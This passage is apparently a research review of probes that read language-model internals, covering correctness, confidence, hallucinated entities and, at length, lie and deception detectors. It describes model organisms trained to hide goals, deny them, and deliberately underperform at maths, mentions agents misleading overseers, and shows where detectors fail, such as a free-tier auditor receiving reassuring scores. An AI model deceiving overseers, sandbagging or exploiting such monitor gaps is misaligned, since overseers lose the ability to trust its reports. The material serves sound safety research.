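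Lu also tried to isolate correctness using two directions. The correctness direction captured the average difference between right and wrong answers with self-judgement held fixed, and the self-judgement direction captured the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers with correctness held fixed. On conflict cases from the other subject, the self-judgement direction ranked answers by self-judgement with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction ranked them by correctness with an AUROC between 0.17 and 0.44, worse than chance. Even on new questions from the same subject, the correctness direction beat chance in only one of eight combinations. Adjusting for the answer's length and its probability under the model did not remove the gap between the two directions.

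The two directions behaved in much the same way on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common human misconceptions. This is about as close as the experiment gets to testing learned falsehoods, although Lu inserted the candidate answers there instead of letting the model write its own. The main experiment required a right answer among the eight attempts, so it excluded the clearest cases, falsehoods that the model repeats every time.

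Lu deliberately selected cases where firm judgements conflict with the truth, so the study doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. It also tested differences of means, so a nonlinear probe or one adapted to the task might do better. The results therefore don't rule out a probe that follows correctness. They do show that good transfer to a new subject, which people often take as a sign that a probe has found truth, can equally be a sign that it has found the model's opinion.

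### When to trust a model's verdict on code

A readout of a model's self-judgement would be more useful with an estimate of when that judgement is reliable. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) treated the judgement and its reliability as separate targets. They worked with computer programs, where running a set of tests determines whether an answer is right.

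Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem and then judged each program with a single "yes" or "no". A program is correct if it passes all its tests, and a verdict is correct if the model accepts a working program or rejects a broken one. Both models were mediocre judges. Their accuracy on working programs and on broken ones averaged between 57% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

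The simplest predictor of a correct verdict was the probability of the "yes" or "no" itself. Another was an ordinary linear probe. Campos and colleagues also adapted two methods that first find the part of the activation that controls the verdict, hoping that such a part would keep its meaning on unfamiliar inputs. Finding it requires an interchange intervention, which they compare to debugging: pause two runs of a program at the same line, copy a variable from one run into the other, and see what happens. With a language model, it goes like this:

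1. Show the model a broken program, ask whether it is correct, and pause the computation at a chosen layer. Left alone, the model would reply "no".
2. Show it a working program, to which it would reply "yes", and save the activation at the same layer.
3. Overwrite one part of the first activation with the same part of the second.
4. Let the first run continue. If the model now replies "yes", the part that changed controls the verdict.

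If the part were just the second number in a list of three, swapping it from (0.1, 1.5, 0.2) into (0.4, −1.0, 0.8) would give (0.4, 1.5, 0.8). A real verdict is spread over thousands of numbers, so the part is a subspace: a small set of directions, each of which mixes all the numbers. If the columns of a matrix R hold these directions, the altered activation is

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base).

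Campos and colleagues trained six directions so that swaps flipped the model's reply when the two verdicts differed and left it unchanged when they agreed. They trained the directions only on programs that the model had judged correctly.

The value probe needs less compute than counterfactual simulation and uses only the six coordinates. It estimates the probability that they encode a "yes", and its score is the distance of that estimate from 0.5. A higher score means the coordinates encode a clearer verdict. Counterfactual simulation copies the coordinates into 16 other runs and measures how consistently those runs then produce the original run's verdict.

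This table gives the AUROC for telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. "New language" means the predictor was trained on programs in one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on programs in another.

| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
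| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

On Qwen, the value probe beat output confidence by 0.11 before the language changed and by 0.09 afterward. Its lead over the best predictor that doesn't search for a subspace, which is a fairer comparison, was 0.04. That lead was small but appeared in all three ways of dividing up the problems. On gpt-oss, the value probe did slightly worse than the ordinary probe, and neither new method was significantly better than the best older one.

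Changing the kind of task hurt performance more. LiveCodeBench contains competition puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. Qwen's predictors trained on LiveCodeBench fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 on BigCodeBench, which is too low to be useful. In the other direction, the value probe reached 0.70, but output confidence reached 0.67 without training labels. No predictor for gpt-oss got above 0.61 in either direction.

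The choice of directions did matter on Qwen. Value probes on random sets of six directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in a new language, while those on the learned set scored 0.70 to 0.75. But a subspace can control a verdict and reveal little about whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps produced the intended reply more than 90% of the time, yet value probes in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58. A "yes" on a broken program may be as firm as a "yes" on a working one.

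One reason for caution about gpt-oss is that it normally reasons before answering, but the experiment made it judge without reasoning. When Campos and colleagues let it reason about 498 of the programs, its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, and it typically used about 1,100 extra tokens per program.

### Hard questions or wrong answers

A score can reach a high AUROC without any information about the answer. Suppose half the questions in a test set are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.90. Yet it gives the same value to any two answers to the same question, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

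Much of what Campos and colleagues found for program correctness fits this pattern. Their predictors of whether a program would pass its tests worked reasonably well in a new language, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. They also transferred between the two benchmarks far better than the predictors of verdicts did. But when the researchers compared only programs written for the same problem, the AUROC in a new language dropped to between 0.58 and 0.64.

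A probe that read Qwen's activation at the end of the problem statement, before any code existed, scored 0.891 within a single language. A probe that read the activation after Qwen had been shown the finished program scored 0.886, so seeing the program did not improve the overall ranking.

The pattern was different on gpt-oss, where a probe at the last token of the code reached 0.86, compared with 0.72 at the end of the problem. It also ranked programs for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.78, so it picked up something about the individual program. That AUROC fell to 0.62 in a new language. The study has no baseline that classifies programs from their visible text, so we can't tell whether the probe found an internal sign of error or a surface feature such as the program's length.

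In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict, before the model answered, whether it would solve the problem. They also examined whether the probes had found what was difficult for humans or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from a maths competition for secondary-school students, with difficulty ratings based on the students' results. They then had models attempt the same problems repeatedly to measure each model's own success rate.

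Probes predicted difficulty for students much better than difficulty for the model. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The two kinds of difficulty are separate signals, and the probe for the model's difficulty better predicted where the model would fail.

This forecast got worse when the model reasoned for longer. On a collection of maths problems, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This may be because success at high effort depends more on what happens during the reasoning, which hasn't started when the probe is applied. But a small neural network used in place of the linear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still have been present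 in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. The high-effort estimates are also less precise because there were fewer failures and only five attempts per problem.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question can test whether a readout tracks more than difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In each synthetic logic puzzle, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

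Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in responses that had not yet stated a conclusion. It predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe scored 0.683, while token probabilities combined with facts about the question's difficulty, such as the number of steps in the proof, scored 0.681. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement just included zero.

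With the question held fixed, the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so difficulty can't explain the result. A hidden sense of error may not explain it either, because a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Kirin also noticed that the wrong answer usually came sooner. Over a larger collection of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first and 52% of the time when it didn't. The probe seems to detect signs of a model rushing to a conclusion, which is useful but isn't the same as checking the logic. On school maths problems, the same comparison gave 53%, too close to chance to count as a success.

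The probe was more helpful once the reasoning was complete. Kirin used it to decide which of 614 answers to 201 logic questions to accept. When it accepted 70% of the answers (about 430), 92.6% of those were right, compared with 88.4% when the decision used only surface features such as length and token probability. That is about 32 errors instead of 50.

Here the probe had access to everything before the line that gives the final answer. When Kirin audited answers from this task, 56% had already stated the correct conclusion by that point. The result is therefore evidence about checking finished answers rather than predicting them. This limitation doesn't matter for the pharmacy, which has the whole answer before it places an order.

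### Confidence and the decision to abstain

So far, probes have shown only that the activations contain information, which the model might not use. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence affects what a model does when it can decline to answer.

Researchers first asked 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability the model gave its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. For GPT-4o, confidence in the first round was the best predictor of abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or features of the wording. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% on the full set.

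Testing causation requires changing a model's confidence while keeping the question the same. Kumaran and colleagues could do this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly favored an answer over abstaining, and separately over 25 on which it did so only weakly. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the two averages couldn't simply reflect whether an answer was right. They then added this difference to the activations on new questions, or subtracted it, and changed nothing else.

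Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence one. Because Gemma answered more questions at the high-confidence extreme, it gave about 43 wrong answers per 100 questions there, compared with about 14 at the low-confidence extreme.

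This test is somewhat circular because the researchers chose the 50 questions partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so a direction defined from them might be expected to change how often it abstains. Their analysis attributes about 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how Gemma acts at a given level of confidence. The first-round measurements avoid this problem because they come from before the models had the option to abstain, and all four models in the study showed the same relation. Together, these results are good evidence that confidence is part of how the models decide whether to abstain, and not just something an outside observer can compute.

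It is much weaker evidence that models have private knowledge of their errors. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from its output probabilities. After controlling for confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the activations predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, about chance.

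The study also supports distinguishing a model's confidence from its self-judgement. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The replies correlated weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, with the probability the model had assigned to the answer. These ratings were worse than that probability at identifying errors, but they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for it. A model's decision to abstain can therefore depend partly on the less accurate measure.

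### Invented names in long answers

A long answer needs more than one score because a paragraph about the antibiotic, for example, might get the dose right and then cite a trial that never took place. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end and can be looked up.

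To get labels, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers about people, scientific topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and marked it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as invented. Training also had to allow for errors in only part of a phrase, such as "born in 2002" when the correct year is 2001, where only the last digit is wrong. They based part of the training penalty on the highest-scoring token in each phrase, so one high score was enough to flag an invented entity, and a genuine entity had to score low on every token.

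On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Adding small trainable components to the language model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90 but slightly changed the model being monitored. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but the reverse was not true, so a detector trained on trivia questions may work poorly on a two-page medical summary.

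These probes probably track missing knowledge more closely than falsehood. A model that invents a citation usually has nothing specific to recall, and its activations plausibly reflect that. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on one model could detect fabrications in text written by another, which they take to mean that the probes capture general patterns of hallucination. If so, any capable reader of the text could pick up part of the signal without access to the internal state of the model that wrote it.

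Errors in the labels limit how much a good score can mean. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, the labelling system caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if a fifth of the entities in a set of answers were invented, only about 56% of the entities labelled as invented would actually be invented. A probe can learn from noisy labels, but an AUROC measured against them partly measures agreement with Claude. The web also repeats many of the falsehoods that models learn from it, so the search could find support for an out-of-date dose, and the probe would then learn to treat that dose as correct.

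### Which decisions these scores can support

The best-supported finding is that readouts track difficulty, confidence and self-judgement. There is little evidence that they track correctness separately from these. That evidence comes mainly from comparisons within a single problem, where the gpt-oss result was fairly good but weakened in a new programming language, and a word-based classifier matched the Ouro result. How much this matters depends on how the hospital wants to use the score.

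An estimate of a question's difficulty is enough to decide who should handle it. If the probe predicts that the assistant usually fails on questions like the nurse's, the query can go to a stronger model or straight to the pharmacist before the assistant answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to route questions this way and report matching the best single model on one maths benchmark at up to 70% lower cost. But such a forecast doesn't help choose between 350 mg and 200 mg once the assistant has proposed both.

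Confidence is a reasonable basis for withholding an answer or looking up a reference when the likely failure is a guess, such as an invented citation or a half-remembered dose. But an answer that passes a confidence check can still be wrong, because some wrong answers will also have high confidence. A pharmacist who reviews only the low-confidence answers will never see those errors, and may come to think that the assistant makes mistakes only when its confidence is low.

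A readout of self-judgement can replace asking the model to check its own work, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a second opinion. Two pharmacists who learned the wrong dose from the same textbook would agree with each other. Similarly, if the probe and the model's "yes" both depend on the same internal judgement, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

To place an order without review, a hospital needs a readout that tracks whether the answer is correct, or a check from outside the model. It could find out how far its probe falls short of tracking correctness by testing it on ordinary mistakes and on doses that changed after the model's training, and by comparing the probe's readings on right and wrong answers to the same question. For a dose listed in the drug reference, looking it up would be simpler.

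## What readouts of honesty track

An honesty probe is supposed to distinguish between an assistant giving a wrong dose because it learned the wrong figure and giving one while internally representing the right figure. The assistant needs better information in the first case, but in the second its other answers are suspect too.

The hope for such a tool is at least as old as Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who proposed standards for what AI systems assert. They suggested that developers of more transparent systems might measure truthfulness or honesty with something like a lie detector. By their own definitions, though, one test could not measure both. For every statement S:

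- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

A system that is honest and has accurate beliefs is truthful, but honesty alone doesn't make its statements true. A lie detector compares statements with beliefs, so an assistant that sincerely recommends an out-of-date dose will pass.

Evans and colleagues also worried that rewarding a system both for being honest and for stating a convenient falsehood could teach it to believe the falsehood. A developer might even induce such a belief on purpose. The group therefore preferred to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an outsider can check without determining what a model believes, and to use honesty checks as a supplement.

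### Mistakes, characters and misleading truths

Papers on lie detection differ in what they try to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not they are actually false. Strategic deception is a third target, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome.

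Other definitions leave out belief. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available from the training data or the prompt, and if misleading a credulous reader would help carry out the prompt's instructions. These definitions are easier to apply without examining the model's internals, but they give no reason to expect that deceptive outputs share a single internal state that a probe could find.

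Three cases at the pharmacy show how far the targets differ:

- Mistake: the assistant recommends an out-of-date dose that it learned from old web pages.
- Character: a nursing tutor asks the assistant to play a careless doctor, and the doctor prescribes ten times the right dose.
- Misleading truth: a manufacturer has instructed the assistant to promote a drug. The nurse asks whether it is safe for weak kidneys, and the assistant replies that no patient in the trial suffered kidney damage. The trial admitted nobody with kidney disease.

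| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? | Is the model trying to mislead the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Character | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes |
| Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each column is a possible target for a readout. Perfect readouts of all three would flag the ordinary lie, so a test set of ordinary lies can't distinguish them. They disagree on the other rows, where a falsehood detector would flag the mistake and the character, while a detector of strategic deception would flag only the misleading truth.

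When an assistant misleads with a true statement, a follow-up question can sometimes draw out a lie that a lie detector could catch. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the assistant whether a trusted third party would judge its statement to be misleading. If it says no but believes otherwise, it has now lied. Asking "Did you lie?" wouldn't work as well, because the assistant could truthfully say no.

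A model's mistakes cause trouble earlier, when researchers label examples. Under the labelling guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the judge should not count an answer as deceptive if the model miscalculated or misread an option, and a contradiction alone is not enough evidence of deception. This is sensible, but to follow it the judge has to know why the answer was wrong.

### Why the labels are missing

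Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody can yet show how well a detector of strategic deception works. Their argument has three premises:

1. Measuring a detector's performance requires examples that are known to be deceptive and examples that are known to be honest.
2. Labelling an example requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do.
3. The examples researchers have now don't supply that knowledge.

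The need for labelled examples is hard to dispute, and it applies equally to detectors that question the model without reading its activations.

The premise about beliefs and aims follows from the definition of strategic deception. For Smith and colleagues, a system believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour. Observers can often work out an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both beliefs and wants. A person's actions can also give away a lie, but a chat model only produces more text. If two of its statements conflict, it may be unclear which one it believes.

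Most of the dispute is over the last premise. Smith and colleagues support it with three kinds of ambiguous example.

A behaviour that misleads people may be only a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, but the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door. To look for a deeper strategy, one could watch how the dog behaves when its owner is visibly sceptical. Researchers can look for one in a model by varying its prompt.

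It is also unclear whether a false statement made in role-play is dishonest. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a guard at a secret facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a story in which the guard snaps to attention, keeps a straight face and gives a false assurance. MASK counts this as dishonest, though the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often answered that an AI safety researcher would, though the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the scenario was.

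A prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the plain instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, not a lie.

These case studies show that labels can be wrong, and other work gives some idea of how often. In the dataset for *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models that had been told to deceive failed to lie in 29% to 41% of examples, depending on model size. For example, when asked which mammal builds a lodge, one model gave the correct answer, the beaver. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset that labels a wrong answer a lie if the prompt warned that the right answer would help build a weapon. A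 second model disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The second model may be wrong in some of these cases, but a detector's score on such data is still hard to interpret.

Under this argument, a probe trained on crude examples might still work well on strategic deception, but researchers would have no good way to find out.

### Ways round the missing labels

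Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds, and judged each one useful but insufficient alone.

The simplest approach is to ignore intent and look for statements that the model believes are false. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but the labels still depend on what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause much the same problems as they do for labeling strategic deception.

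Researchers can also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, there is little doubt that it should be labelled "deceptive". But this method labels any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention as "honest". A detector that only recognised talk of deceit could do very well on such a test and still miss a model that deceives without writing about it.

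A more ambitious approach is to build a model organism, a model that researchers train to have some flaw so that they can study it. For example, they might train it to hold a secret belief and deny it. However, training shapes what the model writes, and researchers still face the original question of whether it holds the belief. Even training on documents that assert a false fact only sometimes implants the belief.

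When researchers study agents doing realistic work, they can compare what the agents do with what they say, but natural behaviour also has more possible explanations. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time never strategically deceived anyone in such settings. That view is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents in those incidents tried to mislead people while apparently aware that their overseers would object.

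The remaining option is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it generalises. It may, but a hospital or developer would need evidence that it does before taking a serious step based on its score, and getting that evidence requires the missing examples.

### A 96% detection rate, corrected

Before this critique appeared, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported one of the strongest results in the field. Bilal Chughtai worked on both papers.

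In one study, researchers trained a linear probe on true scientific statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Each statement appeared once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe had to use whatever the instruction changed in the activations. To score a new answer, they averaged the probe's output over its tokens. They reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

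Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of that pool. The method as described sets it at the 99th percentile of the answers' average scores. The two thresholds can differ a good deal. For example, a short answer with a high average adds only a few tokens to the pool, but it counts as much as a long one in the rate of false alarms per answer. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

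The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks answers, and 73.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate is still a strong result. But the data don't justify the name "strategic deception". The training data contrasted two instructions, and the tests included role-play and a scenario in which the model acts as a trading bot and may lie to its boss about insider trading. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may take such a scenario as a request to play a deceptive character.

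### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues at AISI surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then tried to build examples in which the model demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says.

The researchers made thirteen organisms of their own by training two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, using seven designs. Organisms of one design treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender, while those of another deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the secret behaviour, collected the model's responses and had another model tidy them. They then trained the original model to respond this way without the instructions. To check that an organism held the belief, they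 discarded any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of it.

A model might learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, so the experiments also included unfamiliar tasks where the belief was useful but nobody asked about it. For example, translating "I went to the bakery" into French requires a masculine or feminine ending. The gender organisms acted on the intended gender in 60% of these cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

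Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. The first was a language model that read the full transcript, including the reasoning. The second was Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. The third was a new probe applied to the tested model's activations as it answered "Did you lie?" The fourth looked for patterns in the tested model's output probabilities when it answered 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

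| Detector | Lying on instruction | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The reader of the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs visible in the reasoning.

Size doesn't explain the drop. Across 31 open models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models (rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71). This trend may not hold for lies that come from training, because these models lied after a prompt told them to or pushed them into it.

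The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell so low partly because its threshold, set on ordinary answers, suited the trained organisms' answers badly. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. The probe also got worse at ranking lies above honest answers. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 on the trained organisms, though that is still well above chance.

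Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they help auditors find bad behaviour, even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they justify claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They conclude that current methods are far from the strong hope, while the weak one remains plausible. They also acknowledge that their tests are circular, because proving that a model is lying requires some way to detect what it believes. The tests can therefore cover only lies that some method already reveals.

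Hollinsworth and colleagues replied in October 2026 with much better results on seven of the same organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, such as the result of a search. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads many tokens at six layers. It scores the last exchange twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No" as the reply to "Did you respond truthfully?" The readout is the difference between the two scores.

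On five of the eight organisms, this probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. The gender organisms scored 0.81 and 0.83. In one control, two organisms denied the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. Their transcripts had the same structure, with the reasoning removed. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones, so it could not have depended only on the wording.

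These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because Hollinsworth and colleagues removed doubtful cases, keeping only lies that a reader of the reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged. Comparing the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

The maths organism was the exception, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, and they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, since a model can reason about underperforming while it does maths and fail to recall this in another conversation. But only independent evidence of what the model believes can show whether the probe or the label was wrong. Without it, any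 failure can be blamed on the label, which makes the probe's successes weaker evidence too.

### Whose beliefs count

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials made to enterprise customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. When free-tier users asked about the same goal, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged 2% of these denials.

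One could call this a miss, or say that the model has no such goal when talking to free users and answers them sincerely. Either way, an auditor with a free account would get a reassuring score.

The same question arises when a model plays a character. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows it is lying in that context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each statement with what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat, even if it is fully in character. The paper justifies the definition on safety grounds, since the user reads the same falsehood whatever produced it.

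Three models played 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The checked dataset contained 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. The test was whether eight linear probes from earlier work ranked the assistant's true answers above the characters' false ones.

Most did well at first, but the instructions gave the answer away. Every false answer followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction. They also ran a formatting test, in which a model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The candidate answers are "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3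 70B for some of the probes:

| Probe | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, told to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues, new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.33 means that the probe usually rated the true answer as the more dishonest one. This could be defensible if the probe tracks the character's beliefs. A flat-earther character who says that the Earth is round is contradicting its own beliefs, so such a probe should rate the statement as dishonest.

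The formatting test makes this defence hard to maintain, because no character believes that 7 and 6 make 11. The probes seem to have responded to whether the model obeyed instructions. This is plausible because developers train models both to follow instructions and to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule as well. More data of the usual kind doesn't necessarily help. A probe that Cundy and Gleave trained on nearly 130,000 answers scored 0.90 with the shared character instruction and 0.03 on the formatting test.

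The new probe did well because von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, so obeying meant giving a false answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising given that training. Its 0.98 on characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no such role-play. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 with the shared character instruction.

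### Acting on a high score

If the antibiotic answer gets a high dishonesty score, the assistant may be lying, but it may also be playing a part in a training exercise, or have given the right dose in milligrams when the hospital's instructions asked for grams. The answer could even be correct and still be a lie under the definition of a knowing falsehood, if the assistant believes an out-of-date dose and happens to name the current one while trying to mislead.

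Lies are also likely to be rare in ordinary use. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 answers are lies, and the probe keeps its corrected detection rate of 73.2% and its false-alarm rate of 1%. It would catch about 7 lies and flag about 1,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. That share would still be below 1% at the original detection rate of 96%, when the probe would catch about 10 lies.

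A high score is therefore a reason to check. The pharmacist can look up the dose, which protects the patient regardless of what the assistant believed. To investigate a possible lie, an engineer can remove anything that might have pushed the assistant towards a false answer, such as the manufacturer's instruction to promote its drug, then ask the question again and compare the two answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues use this comparison as one of their criteria for belief. A changed answer would be evidence of a lie, although the instruction might instead have changed what the assistant believed.

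Automatic refusal makes sense where it does little harm, for example if the system can send the question to another model. Where a refusal would delay treatment, these probes don't justify one without a further check. A low score isn't a reason to skip the usual checks either, because even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes and true statements that mislead.

If the investigation confirms a lie, the hospital would have to correct the dose and review the assistant's other answers, including those with low scores. It would also have to stop placing orders based on the assistant's answers until someone has found out why it lied.

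## Whether internals tell more than the output does

Suppose the pharmacy's probe gives a dose a high error score, and the dose turns out to be wrong. The hospital could explain the probe's success in three ways:

- Private information: the activations contained a sign of the error that was absent from the answer, the token probabilities and the model's replies to further questions.
- A saving: asking the assistant the same question ten times would also have exposed the error, but the probe found it at almost no cost.
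- Visible features: the answer was oddly short or cited no source, and anyone who had read enough wrong answers could have noticed the same thing.

The explanation affects what the hospital should buy. If the activations hold private information, the hospital needs a vendor that gives access to them, even if it already runs many other checks. If the probe only saves money, a hospital that can afford the other checks can do without it. If the probe responds to visible features, the hospital can train its own classifier on the text.

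*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) points out that anyone who has the model can reconstruct its activations by running the prompt and response back through it. "Private" therefore can't mean that the information exists only while the model is writing. The important question is whether a reader needs that particular model's weights to recover the information from the text, or whether another capable reader could recover it just as well.

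### Four detectors on the same cases

A researcher can separate these explanations by giving four detectors the same answers and the same labels.

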